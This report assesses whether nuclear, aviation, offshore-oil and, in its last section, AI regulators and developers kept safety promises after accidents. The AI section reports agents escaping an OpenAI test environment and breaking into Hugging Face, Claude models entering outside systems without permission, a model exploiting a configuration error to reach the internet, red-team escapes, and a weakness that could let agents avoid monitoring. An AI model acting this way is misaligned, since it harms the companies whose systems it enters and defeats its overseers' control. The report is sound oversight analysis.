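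The commissioners rejected two further requirements. NRC staff had recommended filters on the vents to trap radioactive material if a crew had to release steam, but the commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and abandoned the idea in 2015. Plant owners had also recalculated the floods and earthquakes their plants might face, and many of the new estimates were worse. A draft rule would have required the emergency equipment to withstand these new hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement, make the existing orders permanent and deal with the new hazards plant by plant. The majority argued that the NRC could already order upgrades where a plant needed them. The two dissenters thought this left plants prepared for outdated hazards. An outsider therefore has to read each plant's file to learn whether its backup equipment would survive the recalculated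 flood.

European regulators ran "stress tests" on reactors in 17 countries to examine how each plant would cope with extreme events and a long loss of power or cooling. Teams from other countries reviewed the results in 2012, and each country then published an action plan with deadlines. By 2015 the European regulators' group was reporting uneven progress and delays in some countries. A count of late actions would mean little, because one country might list a new procedure as an action while another might list a new building.

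France's nuclear regulator wanted almost every reactor to have an additional emergency diesel generator, able to survive extreme earthquakes and floods, by the end of 2018. The operator, EDF, could not finish in time, and the regulator extended the deadline to the end of 2020. But it published the decision and kept the old date on record, so anyone could see that the work was two years late.

### The American overhaul of 2025–26

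In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight of reactors. A bipartisan 2024 law had also called for more efficient inspection. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a 38% cut in direct inspection hours, counting some changes made the year before. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) gives the previous total for a typical two-reactor site as 2,012 hours a year, so about 1,250 would remain.

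Some of the cuts affect work that grew out of accidents. The NRC made emergency planning much stricter after Three Mile Island. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal document that proposed cutting emergency-preparedness inspections by 56%, more than any other kind. The staff had also wanted the team that checks how plants correct their own problems to visit only when something went wrong. According to *Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy), the commissioners kept this inspection routine, but every three years, with two people instead of four and a narrower scope. It is probably the NRC's best chance of catching a plant that has recorded a fix without making it.

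According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), plants will also take over the mock attacks that test their guards, and the NRC will only observe after it phases out its own drills by 2028. Since April 2026, the agency has no longer needed an environmental assessment for each exemption from its fire rules. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* notes that this change is separate from Trump's order and does not alter the safety requirements.

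The NRC justifies fewer inspections by citing 25 years of results. Accident precursors fell by about 60%, emergency shutdowns roughly halved, and the average yearly number of serious inspection findings has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Ho Nieh, the chairman, said the changes "right-size our oversight program", according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Jeremy Groom, a senior official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning now find little because plants manage these areas well.

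This is good evidence that the plants improved, but much weaker evidence that they will stay as good with fewer inspections, because they improved while inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at a typical site. King also acknowledges that some of the fall in serious findings came from a change in how the NRC rates security problems, and precursors showed no clear trend in the latest decade. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but feared that inspectors would overlook things and that more staff would leave.

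The NRC was already having trouble staffing its resident inspector offices. Seven were below 90% staffed in 2025, although the agency reported that this was an improvement. Resident inspectors will now take on some work that specialists used to do. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

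Supporters also argue that the NRC has been too cautious for decades. The order's preamble states that only two of the new reactors authorised since 1978 have entered operation, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The head of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, said regulators were asking "silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). They may be right, but their argument is mainly about licensing new reactors and has little bearing on how often to inspect a 42-year-old one.

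Critics worry most about the NRC's independence. The White House now reviews the agency's new safety rules and may edit them, according to NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025). Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC after Fukushima, compared this with Japan, where regulators had largely let the Fukushima plant police itself. The comparison goes too far for now, since the NRC still keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. Presidential control is also not in itself a retreat from the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. Kemeny's commission wanted an agency head whom the president could dismiss, but it also wanted a permanent outside committee to watch the agency.

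The closest thing to such a committee is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts. The Kemeny Commission wanted to strengthen it, in particular by letting it start the process of making a safety rule. The NRC gave it a weaker power, to recommend a rule and receive an answer within 90 days. On 17 November 2026 the agency published a rule that would remove this power and end the committee's regular reviews of safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the change, and some of it fits the Kemeny Commission's view that the experts should not have to review every licence application. But the power to recommend rules took little effort to keep, and it let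 people outside the agency's management demand a reply.

The commissioners planned a check on their own changes. They told staff to review the new engineering inspections after 24 months and to assess the combined effect of all the reforms, with a target of December 2028 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). But they also suspended a scheduled effectiveness review of the old engineering inspections that would have provided a useful baseline. Staff may increase inspections again after a "significant decline" in safety, but the decision does not define that term.

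The NRC has also raised the threshold for documenting minor findings, so later counts will be lower even if nothing at the plants has changed. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the agency's plan for screening findings, but the agency did not publish the objection. Precursors would be a fairer measure, though after two years a 50% rise from the recent rate of about seven a year would be statistically detectable only slightly more than half the time. Former commissioner Stephen Burns, one of the two dissenters in 2019, told Nilsen that reducing inspections was not "evil" in itself, but the agency would need to evaluate whether it had done the right thing. To do that, it should publish now the number of precursors, emergency shutdowns or equipment failures that would lead it to restore the inspections.

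### Verdicts

In the table, "strong" means independent checks or detailed public records support the verdict. "Moderate" means the evidence is consistent but comes mostly from the regulator or from a few cases. "Weak" means other explanations fit the evidence about as well. Japan has two rows because it replaced its regulator.

| Promise | Was the change made? | Does it work? | Did the danger fall? | Did the change last? |
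|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fire protection, from 1975 | Mostly, with over 900 exemptions and decades of delay (strong) | Partly: several barriers failed tests, and the NRC accepted many repairs on operators' word (moderate) | Probably (weak) | The rules remain, but plants relied on stopgaps for years (moderate) |
| US reforms after Three Mile Island | Nearly all the plant changes, but no single head or permanent watchdog (strong) | Equipment and training probably do; attitudes changed less (moderate) | Probably, but much else changed too (weak) | Partly: resident inspectors remain, but the data office has gone and emergency inspections are shrinking (strong) |
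| Japanese reforms after 2002 | Yes (strong) | No: TEPCO still missed inspections, and the regulator did not act on the tsunami risk (strong) | Not enough to prevent Fukushima (strong) | No: Japan replaced the regulator in 2012 (strong) |
| Japan's new authority, from 2012 | Yes (strong) | Partly: it can stop a plant, but a tip exposed the Hamaoka data (moderate) | Too early to tell (weak) | Mostly, although the age limit is looser (moderate) |
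| US and European responses to Fukushima | In the US, yes, without filters or a general rule on new hazards; in Europe, largely, with delays (strong for the US, moderate for Europe) | Probably, but no plant has faced a comparable disaster (moderate) | Too early to tell (weak) | The US orders became a permanent rule in 2019 (strong); Europe is harder to judge (weak) |

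## The record of aviation and offshore oil regulators

After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, American regulators had to promise to change themselves as well as the companies they oversaw. It is fairly easy to establish what they reorganised or rewrote, but much harder to find out whether they became better regulators.

### The FAA between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

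The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive was compulsory, unlike the service bulletins the FAA had settled for with the DC-10, but it only required airlines to add instructions to the manual on how to stop the nose from dropping. This was a weak corrective action because it depended on pilots reacting correctly in an emergency. The directive also didn't mention MCAS by name, which the House Transportation Committee criticised in its final report on the aircraft.

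On 3 December the FAA finished a risk analysis. It projected that if the flaw was not corrected, as many as 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA believed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within ten seconds. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again pushed the nose down, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had.

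Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA that August, told Congress the agency had thought the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. He would not call the decision a mistake but conceded that it "did not achieve the result that it needed to achieve", according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered thousands of aircraft over decades. If each flew for 30 years, that is one crash every 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the agency would have expected a crash about once in 24 years. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives the previous 737's fatal accident rate as one per ten million flights. At five flights a day, the flaw would have added a little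 over half to that rate.

The estimate was therefore alarming, but probably still far too low. By that estimate, the chance of another crash in the 14 weeks before the Ethiopian accident was only about 1%. When the FAA grounded the MAX, the plane had had roughly two fatal crashes per million flights, 20 times the rate of its predecessor. The estimate's weak point was its assumption about crews. The Ethiopian pilots cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the directive instructed, but then could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They were flying too fast for that, partly because they had left the engines at take-off power. The FAA could have tested its assumption by putting ordinary crews in a simulator without telling them what would fail.

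### What became of the 2020 law

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once, with a force that pilots could overcome. The MAX returned to service in late 2020. The two earlier crashes amounted to a rate of two per million flights. At that rate, 1.5 million flights without a fatal crash would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the crash rate had not changed, and the fleet had flown far more than that by the end of 2024. Counting accidents rarely gives a clear answer within a few years, but it does here because the earlier rate was so high.

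The result is evidence that the new software works, but we can learn little from it about whether the FAA now approves designs more carefully. Boeing employees do much of the approval work for the agency. According to the summary in FAA (2022), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first accident, and that the agency's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs.

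In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, and the agency has more control over the employees who act for it. The FAA promised "comprehensive implementation" of the law, but this covers dozens of provisions, so an outsider has to check them one at a time. Several were late, unfinished or altered:

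- Manufacturers were to have a safety management system, a formal way to find and control hazards. The FAA's rule came out in April 2024, more than three years after the law. Until then, the agency relied on companies to adopt such systems voluntarily, according to FAA's *Summary of Inspector General’s Top Management*.
- The FAA named an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture in January 2023, two years after the law. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers and the rest of its staff had very different views of that culture.
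- The inspector general asked the FAA to revise an internal order that gave staff duties inconsistent with the law. *Revise FAA Order 1100.167B to readjust duties* listed this as open, and as significant, in April 2024.
- The law set a deadline of December 2022 for approving aircraft without modern crew alerts. Boeing was going to miss it with two further versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them that month and required other safety improvements instead.

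Boeing argued for the exemption on the grounds that pilots who switch between versions are safer when the cockpits are similar. Still, the exemption weakened the law's requirement just before it would first have applied.

The inspector general's office told Congress in March 2026 that improving safety was still one of the department's main challenges (Behm 2026). The office has to list challenges every year, so this doesn't show that the reforms failed. A better test would be to check the files for the next few new designs to see whether FAA engineers knew about every late change to a critical system. Counting accidents could take decades to show an improvement, because the relevant number is designs approved rather than flights, and the FAA approves very few new airliners.

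### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair, left no record of opening it, and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place.

The accident therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the FAA had become better at approving designs. It repeated the MCAS failure only if the cause is described very broadly, as a regulator relying too much on the manufacturer's account of its own work. That description has some merit. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but added that the FAA's surveillance had failed to make the company correct repeated problems of the same kind.

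The FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month and sent more inspectors to its factories. Since September 2025, the agency has again let Boeing certify some new aircraft as airworthy, a power it took away for the MAX in 2019. At first, Boeing and the FAA certified them in alternate weeks. If the FAA published the defects that airlines later found in the aircraft each had certified, outsiders could see whether Boeing's checks were as good as the FAA's.

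### Splitting the offshore regulator

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The well released nearly five million barrels of oil over the next three months. The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and enforced safety. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that some of the agency's employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sex with company staff, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026).

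The Obama administration split the agency in three to separate its conflicting missions. One office took over revenue, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing. Safety went to the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) in October 2011. In 2013 the GAO concluded that the department had "fundamentally completed" the reorganisation (GAO, *Management of Federal Oil and Gas Resources*).

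Three years later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) examined the safety bureau's work rather than its structure. It reported that BSEE was still investigating accidents under procedures written before the spill, although earlier reviews had found them inadequate. The bureau also had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it. In 2011 it had made its regional environmental staff report to a chief at headquarters so that regional managers could not neglect their concerns. In February 2015 it put them back under the regional managers without recording why or assessing the risk.

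More than five years after it opened, BSEE also had no agreed way to tell whether it was improving safety. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) describes three attempts to choose performance measures. The bureau hired a contractor in July 2014 and ended the contract six months later. It hired the same contractor again and received 12 measures in March 2016, but didn't use them, partly because it lacked the data. By November 2016 it had drafted 17 measures of its own, but its leaders kept missing the deadlines to review them.

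The GAO put the restructuring on its list of high-risk government programmes in February 2017. *Differing views on BSEE performance* (Bailey, 2017) reported that a National Academy of Public Administration review published in March instead emphasised the bureau's successes. The GAO's lead author also credited BSEE with much progress, mostly thanks to its regional staff, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

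In 2021 the GAO took the restructuring off its High Risk List, as Energy Workforce's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) reported. It also closed all nine recommendations from 2016 as implemented. Several had asked only for documents. One was for a plan to introduce a system for managing investigations, and the GAO closed it when BSEE issued the plan. Another was for an analysis of the risks of the 2015 change in reporting lines. BSEE supplied two analyses and a list of corrective actions, so an outsider can't tell from the closure whether environmental staff regained their independence. The GAO followed the recommendations for years, which is more than most checkers do, but the published reasons for closing them mostly describe what BSEE wrote or approved.

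### A rule that keeps changing

A blowout preventer is a stack of heavy valves that should seal a well when oil and gas start to escape. The one on the Deepwater Horizon's well failed. In 2016 BSEE issued the Well Control Rule, which set stricter requirements for these devices and for well design.

The bureau revised the rule in 2019, leaving most of it unchanged. By then the bureau had reportedly granted 1,700 waivers, according to Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026). That number doesn't show how many of the waivers affected safety. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) described the revision as removing unnecessary burdens "while maintaining safety and environmental protection". In 2023, under another president, the department said the same revision had "weakened certain safety provisions"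 and tightened the rule again.

In February 2026 BSEE proposed restoring some of the 2019 wording. Companies would have 120 days, instead of 90, to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. If BSEE chooses a third party to collect failure reports, companies would no longer have to send them to the bureau too. The proposal, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), says the extra time could keep companies from having to haul equipment up from the seabed too early, which is a reasonable concern. BSEE estimates that the whole industry would save $43,441 a year and expects no harm to safety.

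The savings are so small that even a slight loss of safety could outweigh them. The usual third party is the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which collects the reports confidentially and publishes summaries. Outsiders would still see the trends, but the safety regulator might no longer learn promptly whose equipment had failed.

### The merger of 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would recombine the leasing and safety bureaus, and the interior secretary signed the order to do so on 10 July. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* leaves revenue collection in its separate office. Safety regulation therefore remains separate from revenue collection but no longer from leasing. The new agency's acting head is also the acting director of the leasing bureau, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*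 (2026).

The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's management and computer systems. This is plausible, and an industry association made a similar point to AP about inconsistencies and delays. The department also states that reviews of the disaster blamed failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies" in the old regulator. That is hard to accept, because the presidential commission that investigated the spill wrote in 2011 that the root causes were systemic and called for reform of both government oversight and the industry. The commission recommended a safety agency more independent than BSEE ever became.

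The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks". About a month after the order, the new agency proposed loosening the 2016 safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The department can say that the promise covered only the transition and that a proposal changes nothing until it is final, but anyone who read the promise as a commitment to keep the rules would have been wrong.

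The two bureaus also have fewer staff to enforce the rules. They had about 1,000 employees in 2026, down from 1,500 under President Biden, according to Saving Seafood (2026). The current administration wants to cut another 20%, and Democratic lawmakers have asked the GAO to investigate, according to *Dems requests probe of offshore agency reorganization* from the Office of Rep. Huffman.

No American well has had a comparable blowout since 2010. But US waters had also gone about four decades before 2010 without a very large blowout, under a regulator that was later widely considered inadequate.

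### Britain after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas condensate leaked on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and exploded. The fires that followed killed 167 people. Workers on the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The Department of Energy both encouraged oil production and inspected platforms for safety. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

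Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an existing regulator with no role in promoting oil. Operators then had to write a safety case for each installation, arguing that they had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Since late 1995, installations have needed a safety case accepted by HSE to operate. Operators must also review each case at least every five years.

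A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. HSE did inspect offshore installations, nearly 100 of them between 2004 and 2007, and found that many operators whose safety cases it had accepted were maintaining safety-critical equipment poorly.

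HSE has also counted hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas) since October 1992. They are the right kind of precursor to count, since Piper Alpha began with one. In the late 1990s, HSE classed more than 100 releases a year as major or significant. The number fell to 61 in 2008/09, then rose to 85 the next year. The industry promised to halve its leaks within three years and came close.

As evidence, these figures have several limits.

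- The count began four years after the accident, so there is no baseline from before the reforms.
- The industry set its target after a bad year, so some of the later fall may have been regression to the mean. If the underlying rate had been steady, a change as large as the one from 61 to 85 would have happened by chance about one time in 20.
- British oil and gas output fell by about two-thirds between 1999 and 2013, so leaks per barrel may have risen while the total fell. Leaks per installation would be a fairer measure, because old platforms can leak even when little oil flows through them.
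- A count gives every leak in a category equal weight. In 2012 gas escaped from the Elgin platform for seven weeks, and this was one major release.
- Operators report the leaks, and new European reporting rules changed the definitions in 2015.

Despite the trend, HSE wrote to every operator in 2018, warning that several recent leaks had come close to causing a disaster.

### What reorganising a regulator can prove

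The table uses the same grades of evidence as the one for nuclear regulators.

| Promise | Was the change made? | Does it work? | Did the danger fall? | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA reform of design approval, from 2020 | Largely, with several provisions late (moderate) | Too early to tell (weak) | On the MAX, yes, because of new software (strong); on new designs, too early to tell (weak) | Mostly, but Congress relaxed one requirement (moderate) |
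| US offshore reorganisation, 2010–11 | Yes (strong) | Partly: the GAO found old weaknesses in 2016, then accepted the bureau's documents (moderate) | Unknown (weak) | Only for revenue; leasing and safety merged in 2026 (strong) |
| US Well Control Rule, 2016 | Yes, with many waivers (moderate) | Probably (weak) | Unknown (weak) | Mostly, but two administrations have revised it and a third revision is pending (strong) |
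| British offshore reforms, from 1991 | Yes (strong) | Mostly, although HSE found poor maintenance (moderate) | Probably: serious leaks fell, but nobody counted them before (moderate) | Yes (strong) |

Outsiders can confirm a reorganisation from an organisation chart, which makes it attractive to a government that needs to show quick results. This also explains how the GAO could declare the American reorganisation complete in 2013 while investigators were still using the old procedures. Finding out whether the separation worked would have required a record of how often leasing officials overruled safety staff before and after the split. Nobody seems to have kept one, so supporters and opponents of the 2026 merger are both guessing about its effect on safety.

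Britain's record looks better, but moving the regulator may not be the reason. The government also gave operators a new legal duty and started counting leaks, all within a few years, so nobody can separate the effects. The British change was harder to undo because Parliament wrote it into law. In the United States, the leasing and safety bureaus both answered to the same assistant secretary, and interior secretaries needed only an order to separate them and later to merge them.

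The merger is a chance to collect a baseline. The Interior Department reports nearly 1,300 offshore structures and about 11,980 oil and gas inspections in 2025, or roughly nine per structure. Outsiders can check whether that figure falls. They can also check whether inspectors find fewer violations per visit, which could mean they are keeping the number of inspections up by making shorter visits. The agency's director must report on the inspection programme to the secretary by July 2027. The order does not require the director to send the report to anyone else, so outsiders will probably have to ask for it.

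## What has been promised after AI incidents, and what can be checked so far

Few AI regulators have existed long enough for anyone to judge whether they keep their promises. Most of the promises that followed the AI incidents of 2026 came from developers, and were mainly to change their own practices. The company whose safeguards had failed usually also investigated the failure and decided when to resume work. Outsiders can often find out whether a developer made a promised change, and sometimes whether it works, but the promises are only months old, so it is too early to say much about whether the danger fell.

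The best-known incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident.

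### What governments have done

The US federal government has relied on the companies' consent. A month before the break-in, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether the report appears, but the group's job does not include inspecting companies.

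The European Union has a binding AI Act, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission proposed the delay in 2025, so it wasn't a response to the break-in. In Britain, the government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the government doesn't have to act on its recommendations.

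Australia, a possible regulator, has also been a victim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after July. An outsider in Australia could start by asking the affected agency when the developer told it about the intrusion and what evidence of a repair it has seen.

### A score for the promises of 2023

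Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 of the companies had already signed a set of eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the models' limitations and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the companies had kept these promises. The commitments included no test of whether they had been kept, so the researchers broke the wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator.

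The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero could mean that a company had done nothing, or that it had done the work without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe how they guard their weights, so the 17% may reflect secrecy more than neglect. The method was also biased the other way, in companies' favor, because each company controlled its own score by choosing what to publish. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports to treat the companies equally, so no other account could contradict a company's own.

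The score therefore covers only the first question, whether the company made the change, and only as far as its documents show. About 18 months after the period the score covers, the top scorer's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the 30 indicators covered whether a test environment could contain the model, so the break-in doesn't make the score wrong, but it does show that people can learn little about a new danger from a good score on old promises.

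It is also unclear whether the 2023 commitments are still in force. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to them, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump's administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the commitments. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 Accord had also signed the 2023 commitments.

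### What OpenAI promised after the break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and promised to publish a technical report "in the coming weeks", which it did on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own report described warning signs the company had missed weeks before the break-in. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that earlier period.

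The three outside investigators also had little time, spending six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these details come from what the investigators themselves wrote.

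OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, contains the main pledges to change. They cover isolation, monitoring and alignment, and some are easier to check than others.

Isolation means cutting off the systems that run models from the internet and from each other. OpenAI wrote that it had designed its new controls so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to reach the internet. Isolation is the strongest of the three kinds of corrective action because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, though OpenAI's claim could still prove false.

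OpenAI's monitoring uses automated detectors that check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) and all evaluations, whenever either involves tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The 30-minute target for alerts applies only after something is detected, so a company could meet it every time and still miss the worst behaviour.

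The alignment pledge is the vaguest. OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", meaning evidence that a model does what its developers intend, but it did not specify how strong that evidence must be. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it wrote for itself, but gave no date.

### The pauses

OpenAI has stopped work several times without any regulator forcing it to. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the break-in, it reported that it had suspended internal use of a long-running model after seeing failures its tests had missed, and had restored limited access after adding safeguards (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). After the break-in, it halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time. In August it announced a two-week pause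 in reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

Then, on 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

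Before resuming training, OpenAI ran a fairly realistic test in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped, and found ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and invisible to its monitoring, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. There could still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitoring would catch. An outsider would want to see the results of a second round of tests, run after the repairs by people who don't work for OpenAI.

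Outsiders' findings so far suggest that such a test would be worthwhile. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reported. In the NTSB's terms, this would be a closure based on the recipient's response.

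### Was September a recurrence?

The answer depends on how broadly one describes the cause, and on what OpenAI had claimed to have fixed by 20 September.

The immediate causes were different. In July the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face, while in September a model used a configuration error. The broader cause was the same: OpenAI ran a capable model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the model found a gap that staff had missed. The broader description seems more useful. The FAA spent years removing sources of sparks from fuel tanks one at a time and kept finding new ones, and OpenAI's testers found more gaps as soon as they looked.

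In August OpenAI wrote that it had "started implementing" stronger requirements, and it was still holding back many runs of Astra, its most capable model at the time, until it could move them to safer systems. But it had also described controls that were supposed to keep working after a single compromise. Its technical report set out steps to prevent a similar incident "from recurring", according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). If one configuration error was enough to let the model out, either the new controls didn't cover that run or they didn't work as designed.

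The September incident seems to repeat July's failure to contain a model, but not the harm. OpenAI says it contained the September incident, whereas in July the agents reached another company's servers. Monitoring may have improved, but one incident is weak evidence of that. OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by publishing how long the model had access before the first alert and how long staff then took to stop it. Outsiders could compare both times with the 30-minute targets from August. Knowing when the error was introduced would also help, because if it predated the August overhaul, the overhaul missed it.

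### Employee-like access

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched a pledge by Anthropic, promising that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with agreed access to its systems and staff.

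| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | A team of six for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; later, probably, its monitoring | Only that run at first, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
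| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

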